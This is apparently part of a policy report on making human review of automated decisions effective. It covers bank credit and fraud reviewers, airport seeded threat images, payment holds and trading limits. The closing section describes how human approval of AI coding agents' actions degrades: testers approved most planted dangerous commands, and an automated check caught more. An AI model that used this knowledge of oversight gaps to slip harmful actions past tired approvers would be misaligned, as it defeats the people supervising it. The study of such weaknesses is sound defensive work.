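Some financial officials doubt that reviewing individual decisions should be the main protection. Alexander (May 2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, put more weight on keeping overall accountability. This means that an identifiable person or firm answers for the system's results, whether or not an employee approved each one.

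In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime already makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a financial firm, and they can face penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, both will stay unchanged as AI spreads, although the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous systems. TLT, another law firm, reports that the Mills Review expects people to move from doing tasks to setting limits and overseeing results.

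Holding the executive who sets the budget accountable has a practical advantage over a rule about reviewers' conduct. That executive also decides how many reviewers there are, a decision the rule may not cover. At US Bank, for example, a junior investigator could not have lifted the caps on alerts or hired more staff.

Its weakness is that executives answer mainly for failures that are discovered, and wrong refusals rarely are. A bank with strong accountability and no individual review might therefore become careful about lending too much but learn little about the people it wrongly refused. Penalising an executive years later also wouldn't help the applicant with the repaid £900 debt, who needs someone to correct her case now so she can get the car.

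The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, collects examples of good and poor practice. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that these findings reveal little about what the regulator expects and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. His firm advises companies on such questions. An executive who has to take "reasonable steps" can't tell from that phrase whether giving a reviewer two minutes per referral is reasonable.

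### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which the EDPS and the Dutch authority both cite, questions whether such rules protect people. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people generally can't do what the policies require. The rules may then make matters worse by legitimising flawed software. An agency can adopt a doubtful system because a person will check it, and when the system causes harm, the agency or the software's maker can blame that person.

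In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its makers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

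Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine that justification and approve or reject it. In the case of Robodebt, a public examination of the averaging formula might have stopped the scheme, whereas longer reviews by staff would not have.

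One objection is that approval in advance can't deal with errors in individual cases. A system that deserves approval will still misread some payslips, and only the applicant or someone who looks at her case is likely to notice. Green's proposal doesn't rule out such checks, but it would not allow an agency to cite them as a reason to accept bad software. The EDPS similarly holds that human oversight should complement a sound system rather than make up for a defective one.

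Whether people can oversee algorithms also depends on the conditions in which they work. In the trade-credit experiment, companies that could adjust the software's score had fewer late payments afterwards. In several laboratory experiments, people rejected more bad advice when they had more time. These results weaken the general claim that oversight fails, but they are little evidence that it works in an organisation that allows two minutes per file, because its reviewers do not work in those conditions.

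Green's demand for evidence would be most useful if it covered workload. An agency might test its reviewers with 12 minutes per case, find that they catch most errors, and then send them six times as many cases. The test would no longer be evidence of how well they review in practice. The regulator could prevent this by approving the oversight only for the tested time per case and requiring a new test if the workload grew.

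## Controls that protect reviewers' time and attention

To meet Green's demand for evidence, organisations need to know what they can change so that reviewers really check each case, and how to tell whether the change worked. Little research tests such controls on people doing their ordinary jobs. Most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research in real settings as only beginning.

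| Control | Best available evidence | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload cap | Field experiment at an airport, on session length | Send fewer cases to reviewers |
| Minimum viewing time | Advice, plus a laboratory test of a 30-second wait | Leave the file open and do something else |
| First judgement before the advice | Laboratory experiments with mixed results | Enter any answer, then follow the software |
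| Written reasons for agreeing | Advice only | Paste a stock phrase |
| Second reviewer | Advice and a court ruling | Copy the first reviewer |
| Seeded cases | Four years of airport records | Learn to recognise the fakes |
| Pay that counts accuracy | Experiment with Indian loan officers | Refuse every doubtful applicant |

### Workload caps and staffing

A workload cap limits how many cases a reviewer handles in a day, or how long they work without a break. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for technical and compliance staff, recommends that organisations give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough time for their tasks, but it gives no figures and cites no trials.

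The best evidence comes from airport security. EU rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images of baggage for 20 minutes at a stretch, then they must take a break or change tasks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, randomly assigned screeners either to keep to this limit or to work for up to 60 minutes. They analysed four months of work by 41 screeners. The X-ray system sometimes added fake weapons to the images, so the researchers knew which ones each screener had missed.

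In the longer sessions, screeners found a steady share of fakes when the pace was low or average. When the pace was high, they sped up as the session went on and found fewer. An earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues cite showed the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, the share found fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

A limit on continuous work therefore seems to help mainly when cases come fast. The researchers suggest that regulators consider allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. But screeners in the longer group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The researchers assigned session length at random but not pace, so busy periods may have differed from quiet ones in other ways. Screeners had at most 20 seconds per bag, so their work is very different from reading two years of accounts.

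For a bank, the main cost of capping daily files is staff. At 12 minutes a file, the cap would be 30 files a day per reviewer, so 1,800 daily referrals would require 60 reviewers instead of 10. The bank also has to decide what happens to files above the cap, or it may end up suppressing cases as US Bank did.

If a cap counts files, reviewers can get round it by picking the short ones and leaving the hard ones to colleagues. The bank could instead weight each file by how long it takes to review. If a routine file takes 5 minutes and counts as one point, a 40-minute file counts as eight, and a six-hour day is worth 72 points. That is enough for 24 routine files and 6 hard ones, which is one reviewer's share of the 300 referrals in the earlier example.

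### Minimum viewing times

Software can disable the "confirm" button until a file has been open for a set time. This control is cheap to build and would have stopped a Cigna doctor from submitting 50 denials in 10 seconds.

A minimum review time long enough to ensure careful reading would waste time on easy files. Suppose the bank sets it at 8 minutes for all 300 referrals. The 240 routine files, which need 5 minutes each, would take 1,920 of the team's 3,600 minutes. That would leave 28 minutes for each of the 60 hard files instead of the 40 they need. A one-minute minimum avoids this problem but stops only the most obvious rubber-stamping.

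During a forced wait, a reviewer can also open the file, answer emails until the button becomes active, and then confirm. In the experiment on student grades, extra seconds helped little unless people knew that the AI was unsure. A forced wait is likely to work better if the screen also gives the reviewer a reason to look, such as a warning that the payslips don't match the form.

### A first judgement before the advice

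Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make reviewers think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

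In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In one forcing design, they made their own decision first and could then revise it. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

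Across all the meals, however, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants presumably rejected more of the AI's good advice as well as more of the bad. This matters less to a lender that employs reviewers specifically to catch wrong refusals, but the lender should still count how many correct recommendations its reviewers overturn.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they least liked and trusted. A bank that chooses between screens by asking reviewers which they prefer could therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

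Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a study in which radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis first found the AI less helpful and were less likely to agree with it, which is an improvement only where the AI is wrong.

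The kind of question reviewers have to answer may matter more than how often they are interrupted. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally tiring. Asking both kinds of question worked no better, and participants wrongly believed that the "what if" questions helped more.

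This could suit the AI-written credit memos that banks now use. In the earlier example of a manufacturer whose largest contract ends in March, having to state what the memo assumed about future revenue would give the reviewer a reason to open the contract. But Ghosh's participants were writing with an AI, not assessing borrowers, so a bank would have to test the idea.

The main drawback of requiring a first judgement is that the reviewer must read the file before seeing the advice, which takes time. In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure took about a third longer when they had to answer first. A hurried reviewer can avoid the extra work by entering "refuse" every time and then switching to whatever the software recommends.

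The bank can detect this because it now has two answers for each case. As *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains, when a person sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether they would have reached the same answer alone. Recording the reviewer's answer before showing the recommendation removes that doubt. If a reviewer's first answers are all the same or unrelated to the files, the reviewer is probably not making a first judgement.

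A lender might achieve the same result by having the software explain its recommendation, if the explanation makes the recommendation easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. An explanation such as "Unpaid debt of £900, see credit report and bank statement" might meet that condition if it links to both documents, but a list of twenty weighted factors probably would not.

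### Written reasons for agreeing

Many organisations ask for written reasons only when a reviewer overrides the software. As in the earlier model of override paperwork, this biases reviewers towards agreeing, because agreeing takes less work. Requiring the same paperwork for both decisions removes that bias.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends recording reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing the agreements. The ICO asks organisations to log overrides, the reasons for them, and what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions. Neither recommendation is based on a trial.

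The form has to be short. If each of 300 referrals required 10 minutes of writing, the forms would take 3,000 of the team's 3,600 minutes. At one minute each, they would take 300 minutes, or most of one reviewer's day.

Short forms make it easy for reviewers to enter stock phrases, such as "file reviewed, recommendation appropriate", and a reviewer can now ask an AI model to write a more convincing one. The bank can make this harder by asking for a fact that isn't in the software's summary, such as the date of the last payment on the listed debt. The reviewer who refused the applicant with the repaid £900 debt would then have had to look for a payment. Such a fact may be more useful to an auditor than a long written assessment. In the Indian experiment on pay, loan officers paid by volume rated applicants' risk more favourably, even though the ratings did not affect their pay.

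### Second reviewers

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one missed. If each reviewer independently catches 75% of errors, about 6% (25% of 25%) will get past both.

If the bank doesn't hire more reviewers, the second review takes time from the first. In the signal detection model, one reviewer with 100 seconds catches 90% of wrong recommendations. Two reviewers with 50 seconds each catch 65% individually and 88% together, if either one can override. They also overturn about twice as many correct recommendations as one of them would alone. The loss is larger when there are only 50 seconds in total: one reviewer catches 65%, but two with 25 seconds each catch only 54% together. A bank short of time would do better to give it all to one reviewer.

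The calculation also assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes won't be independent if the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and signs beneath it, or if both rely on a credit report that contains the same error. To get a separate opinion, the bank would have to hide the first decision from the second reviewer. It might use the second reviewer only for refusals or files where the first reviewer was unsure.

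Second reviews can also count as legal evidence that decisions were not solely automated. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes an Austrian ruling in which the court accepted several controls as such evidence, including training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, moderation of decisions and the right to an independent review. The ruling gives organisations a legal reason to have these controls but doesn't show how many errors they catch.

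### Making the work less monotonous

None of these controls makes reviewing more interesting, and people hurry when they are bored. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. As part of their normal jobs, the tutors read conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week.

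The tutors' workload was manageable, but they called the task boring and tedious, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They were also unsure what the assistant was supposed to do and whether their comments changed anything. More time per conversation would not have solved these problems.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share interesting ones with colleagues, receive feedback on their comments and send messages to students. The researchers also adjusted the assistant based on the tutors' earlier comments, so that the tutors could see that commenting had an effect.

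The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing. In the questionnaires, all but one said they felt more competent at the task afterwards. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, because the assistant had changed only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a job in which reviewers never see what happens after they intervene.

The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new screen, so it can only suggest what might help. It also did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it can't show whether more satisfied reviewers are more accurate. A lender should be especially careful about copying the filter. Tutors liked being able to choose stimulating conversations, but an applicant with a dull, complicated file needs a reviewer as much as any other applicant. Telling reviewers what happened to their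 overrides is less risky and would address the tutors' most persistent complaint.

### Why the override rate misleads

A manager might check whether a control works by looking at how often reviewers override the software. Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
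|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 2% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 2% of cases at random | 2% | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Confirms everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |

If 2% of automated decisions are wrong, a reviewer who overrides only those decisions has the same override rate as one who overrides 2% at random. The random reviewer appears more independent than one who confirms everything, but leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions. If a manager sets a 2% override target, reviewers can meet it without reading any files.

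*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends considering it alongside the time spent on reviews and an examination of individual cases. A sudden change in the rate can still be informative. If overrides fall from 2% to 0.2% during a busy December and neither the software nor the mix of applicants has changed, reviewers have probably stopped examining the decisions.

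Another test is to change the score that reviewers see. Two equally accurate models often give the same person different scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment in selective US college admissions that examines whether experts' decisions depend on which score they see. If they do, the experts are letting an arbitrary choice of model affect the outcome instead of correcting for it. A big advantage of this test is that a lender could run it without knowing which applicants would have repaid. But reviewers who ignored every score would also pass, so passing doesn't show that their decisions are good.

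### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known error that the organisation places in a reviewer's queue. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, the system that produced the fake weapons in the experiment on session length. It adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of about 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake.

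Fake threats also train security screeners. Screeners tend to miss things they rarely see, and real bombs are extremely rare. With the fakes, they see threats more often and get regular feedback. People who review the decisions of accurate software have a similar problem, because they rarely see errors.

Fake threat images are a useful test only if the screeners who find them also find real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million fakes that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Performance on the fakes predicted performance in the covert tests. Earlier research had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

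The ICO suggests testing reviewers of automated decisions by giving them deliberately misleading information, which it calls "mystery shopping", but it cites no trial evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in AI agents' work to test the people who check it at AI developers, and notes that nobody has yet published such a test of those reviewers.

Suppose the bank plants 60 files with errors and its reviewers catch 45, or 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60), about 5.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 11 points, so the 95% interval is about 64% to 86%. If reviewers caught 51 out of 60, or 85%, after the bank introduced a new screen, it could not be confident that the screen had helped, because a 10-point difference could easily be chance. To halve the margin, the bank would need four times as many files, or 240.

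Testing a team is much quicker than testing one person. If 3% of the bank's 300 daily referrals are seeded, the team gets nine seeded cases a day and reaches 60 in seven working days. In the airport data, about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only if the fakes were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. A loan reviewer, who sees about one seeded case a day, would need over five months to see 100.

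Reviewing the nine seeded files takes 108 minutes a day at 12 minutes each, or 3% of the team's time. Someone also has to prepare the files and make sure that no decision on a fake applicant reaches a credit bureau.

Convincing fake threat images are hard to make. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their airport. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the system added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it added the weapon to a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

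Loan reviewers might notice that every fake applicant planted to test them has a new email address or no previous contact with the bank. Real past files, with the names changed and a known error put back, would be harder to recognise as tests. But the bank can plant only the errors it has thought of, and a 75% score on misread payslips gives little indication of how often reviewers notice a missing contract.

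Where the bank puts the seeds also affects what the test measures. If it plants 100 faulty applications before the software sorts them, the software may refer only 60 to a person. If reviewers catch 45 of those, they have caught 75% of the faulty applications they saw, but the whole process has caught only 45% of those planted. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends this end-to-end measure for AI developers. At US Bank it could have revealed the suppressed alerts, which a test of the investigators alone would have missed.

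### What time logs add and miss

A log of when each file was open can prove that a review was too short, as the count of 121,000 denials did at Cigna, but not that a longer review was careful.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives an example of misdirected review effort. Participants oversaw an AI agent whose work contained planted defects. In one task, the agent failed to subtract refunds. A participant who tested cancelled charges would have missed this defect, even though the test was relevant. Neither participants' activity nor their confidence indicated whether they had caught the errors.

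A shorter review time can also be a good sign. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster with a new display that set out the task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. The display also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Neither "more efficient" nor "less careful" quite describes this result, but a manager with only the time log might conclude either.

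Logs are more useful if they record which documents the reviewer opened, especially when combined with seeded cases. Suppose a seeded case lists a £900 debt as outstanding when the applicant has repaid it, and the reviewer misses the error. If the log shows that the reviewer never opened the bank statement, the likely causes are haste or too much trust in the software. If the reviewer opened it and still missed the payment, training or a clearer layout may help more than extra time. Reviewers who know about the log can click through every document without reading it, so the log is most reliable when they have no reason to do that.

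### Pay and appraisal that count more than speed

The simplest way to stop rewarding haste is to pay a fixed salary and drop the bonus for completed files, but this gives reviewers no new reason to be careful. In the Indian experiment, officers read more when they were paid for good decisions, but not when they had to wait three months for the money.

Seeded cases could shorten that wait, because the bank knows the right answer on the same day. They can also include wrong refusals, which ordinary loan records almost never reveal. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how many fake threats they find, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold. None of the trials covered here tests such a bonus on loan reviewers.

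Scores used to set one person's bonus must be more precise than scores used for a team average. Buser and colleagues treat a reliability of 0.7 as enough for a first indication, but cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone. By the standard formula they use, if 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, it takes about 170 to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. A loan reviewer who gets one seeded file a day would need more than a year and a half to reach 0.9. Until then, the bank could use the scores to decide whom to help, and pay any bonus to the whole team.

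The bank must also account for false alarms when it calculates the bonus. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists the four possible results of a screening decision: finding a threat, missing one, stopping a harmless bag and letting a harmless bag through. A reviewer who gets a bonus only for finding planted errors can earn it by overriding whenever anything looks odd. The bank therefore has to plant files with correct recommendations too, and reduce the bonus for each one the reviewer overturns. If it takes away too much, reviewers will go back to confirming whatever the software recommends, which is why Darapaneni and colleagues advise that an override should not harm a reviewer's career.

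## Controls for decisions too fast or too many to review one by one

Workload caps and seeded cases help only if someone can review each case before the decision takes effect. Nobody can do that for every instant payment or every order a trading program sends. The organisation then has to choose which cases people see and protect the rest another way.

### Sending people the cases where they help most

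The bank in the car-loan example uses a simple kind of selective referral. Its software decides the clear cases and refers applications scoring from 600 to 639 to people. A more advanced method, called learning to defer, estimates for each case whether a person or the software is more likely to decide it correctly.

Testing such methods requires many analysts' decisions on the same cases, which fraud departments rarely have. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) therefore added the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts to a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Each analyst could take only a set number of cases from each batch, and in some tests half of the analysts were absent.

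In the simplest method the researchers tested, the software ranks applications by risk, declines the top 5%, sends the next riskiest to analysts until they reach their limits, and accepts the rest. The researchers counted a missed fraud as roughly 19 times as bad as a wrongly declined applicant. When analysts took up to a fifth of the applications, the weighted total of mistakes was about 18% lower than when the software decided alone. When they took up to half, the reduction was almost the same, presumably because the extra applications contained few frauds. A fraud team with a good ranking may therefore lose little by leaving most cases unreviewed.

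*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also chooses which analyst gets which case. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly, and can be trained on past cases that were each decided by only one analyst. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding any analyst's workload limit.

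Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best analyst for one case may be needed more for another. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of judging the first case correctly and Ben has a 90% chance. On the second, Ana has a 90% chance and Ben has 60%. Giving the first case to Ana and the second to Ben yields an expected 1.55 correct decisions, while swapping them yields 1.8.

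The researchers, most of whom work for the fraud-software company Feedzai, tested the method with nine simulated analysts. It cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better in five of six scenarios than a method that gives each case to the best available analyst, and the comparison was inconclusive in the sixth.

But the simulated analysts' chance of error depends on the application and the software's score, not on how many cases they have that day. If a manager doubled everyone's limit, the simulation could predict better decisions even though real analysts would start to skim.

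Human reviewers also react to the mix of cases they receive. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that participants were less accurate on whichever kind of case made up most of their queue. After giving the same answer many times in a row, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one. An uneven mix also makes analysts harder to appraise, because an analyst who gets the most difficult files will appear to do worse. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

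### Errors the software is sure about

Selective referral fails when the software is confidently wrong, because nothing marks the case as doubtful. In the simulated fraud department, the software caught 57.9% of frauds at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, 1,100 of them fraudulent, and reviews only those above that threshold. Its analysts will see about 637 of the frauds, and the other 463 fraudulent applicants will get accounts without review, however well the bank assigns its analysts.

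The same thing can happen to an honest borrower. If the repaid £900 debt had lowered the applicant's score to 580 instead of 615, the bank would have refused her automatically. A credit score estimates the risk implied by the data, so false data can put it far from the cut-off.

The software may also never receive feedback on such errors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that receives the right answer only for cases it refers, and only after an expert has worked through the queue. If the system wrongly accepts a certain kind of application with high confidence, it refers none of them and receives no evidence of the mistake. A bank can avoid this by sending reviewers a few randomly chosen cases that the software classifies with high confidence.

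### Holding a suspicious payment

An organisation can also make time for a review by delaying the decision. UK banks must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have let them hold a payment for longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud.

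If a customer orders a payment on a Monday morning, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish those grounds. By then it must normally also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information the bank needs. It can then hold the payment until the end of Friday while it questions the customer or others.

The rule gives more time to investigate but not to make the first judgement. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires suspicion to have an objective factual basis, and treats an unusual payment only as a reason to start asking questions. Software can flag an unusual payment instantly, but someone may still have to find the factual basis by Tuesday evening.

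A hold gives the bank time to ask the customer about things only the customer knows, such as who suggested the payment, and to talk them out of paying. Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that customers who trust a fraudster may otherwise pay through another bank.

But a hold gives analysts more time without adding staff, so if alerts keep arriving faster than analysts can close them, the backlog will eventually take longer to clear than the hold allows. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, counts alerts that analysts don't reach in time as expired. It also assumes that analysts stop 85% of flagged payments made by account thieves, but only 55% of those that a fraudster persuaded the victim to make. These figures are guesses, though it makes sense that fraud is harder to recognise when the customer made the payment.

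Banks have a financial reason to hold doubtful payments. They must refund eligible fraud victims up to £85,000 per claim, according to an evaluation by Frontier Economics (2026). If they hold a legitimate payment, they owe the customer only the resulting charges and interest. The FCA says this doesn't include profit from a missed investment. The main protection for honest customers is therefore the requirement that banks have reasonable grounds for holding a payment.

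It is hard to tell how much fraud the holds prevent. When the Treasury minister Rachel Blake was asked in Parliament how often banks had used the power in 2025, she replied that its use was a matter for payment providers (*Payments*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that fraud losses fell by £73 million a year under the refund rule. But that rule began three weeks before the holds did, so the fall can't show how much the holds contributed. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million in the first half of 2026.

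### Sanctions checks and the ten-second payment

EU lawmakers removed a check on instant euro payments rather than allow more time for it. Under a regulation adopted in 2024, the money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds. Banks used to compare the names on each payment with the EU's sanctions lists. Most matches involved innocent people with similar names, but a person had to confirm this, which is impossible in ten seconds. Banks therefore rejected many legitimate payments.

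Since January 2025, banks that offer instant payments have had to check their own customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, and immediately after the EU adds a name. They may not repeat this check during an instant payment. Both the sender and the recipient are still covered because their own banks check them.

Checking customers instead of individual payments reduces the work as well as moving it. If a customer who makes 200 payments a year shares a name with someone on a sanctions list, checking every payment could produce 200 alerts about whether they are the same person. Checking the customer produces one alert, which a reviewer can spend an hour on without delaying a payment.

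Checking customers daily works for sanctions because a customer's status stays the same from one payment to the next unless the list changes. The check would not detect fraud, which depends on the individual payment. A customer can make 199 ordinary payments and send the 200th to a fraudster. Daily checking also requires each bank to rely on the other's work.

### Limits set in advance

In share trading, ten seconds is a long time to hold an order for review. The market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. People set the limits when they have time to think, and the software applies them to every order.

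The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its controls did not stop a stream of faulty automated orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an obsolete program on that server began sending orders continuously. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders.

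Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During trading, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not linked it to any control that could stop the orders. The firm built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second, so a working automatic limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

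Automatic stops can also give people time to decide what to do next. US share trading normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. Similarly, a lender whose software usually refuses 40% of applicants could suspend automatic refusals whenever the refusal rate reaches 55% over several hundred applications. This might catch a faulty update before it affects thousands of people.

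A limit on totals can't detect one wrong refusal among thousands of correct ones. It also won't detect an error that has been there from the start, because the bank will have based its normal refusal rate on decisions that already included the error.

### Random samples after the decision

An organisation can check a random sample of decisions later to find errors that don't trigger a limit. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This holds whether the organisation made 100,000 decisions or 10 million, so the method works however fast decisions are made.

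The reviewer still has to recognise the error. If reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to 86%. A sample also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Finding three errors in 300, the expected number, is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

A sample can easily miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose 1% of applicants have recently moved from abroad, and the software gets a fifth of their cases wrong because it misreads foreign credit records. A sample of 300 will include about three of these applicants, and has a 55% chance of including none of the wrong decisions about them. The bank can draw a separate sample of 300 from this group, but only if it thinks to check the group.

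Sampling also does little directly for people outside the sample. The bank that receives 6,000 applications a day makes 120,000 decisions in 20 working days. If 1% are wrong, that is 1,200 errors, and a monthly sample of 300 will contain about three of them. If those three share a cause, the bank can search for the other cases and correct them. Otherwise the remaining 1,197 people have to complain, and checking a sample does not satisfy their right to a review. Correction may also come too late, as when a fraudster has already moved the money.

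A random sample has a big advantage over selective referral because it includes the software's high-confidence decisions. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes using random audits to decide what to automate. The software may decide alone only in score ranges where audits with known outcomes support it, and analysts decide the remaining cases. This gives an organisation evidence about the software's high-confidence decisions before it stops reviewing them.

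### AI agents that keep asking for approval

An AI agent can make more decisions in a single task than one person can review. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was originally set to ask its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue": people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of several agents can fail.

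Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a low override rate, this figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides a better test. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, in effect a seeded case. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

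Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since the check lets its agents work longer without interruption. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. But these two factors would have to account for a very large gap between the check and the testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

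Asking for approval less often can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks five times with one that asks hundreds of times, where the dangerous request reaches a reviewer who is tired and used to clicking "approve". On Anthropic's figures, a person who gets few requests catches 17% of the dangerous commands among them, and one who gets many catches 5%. At those rates, asking less is safer than asking about everything only if the few requests include at least 30% of the dangerous commands.

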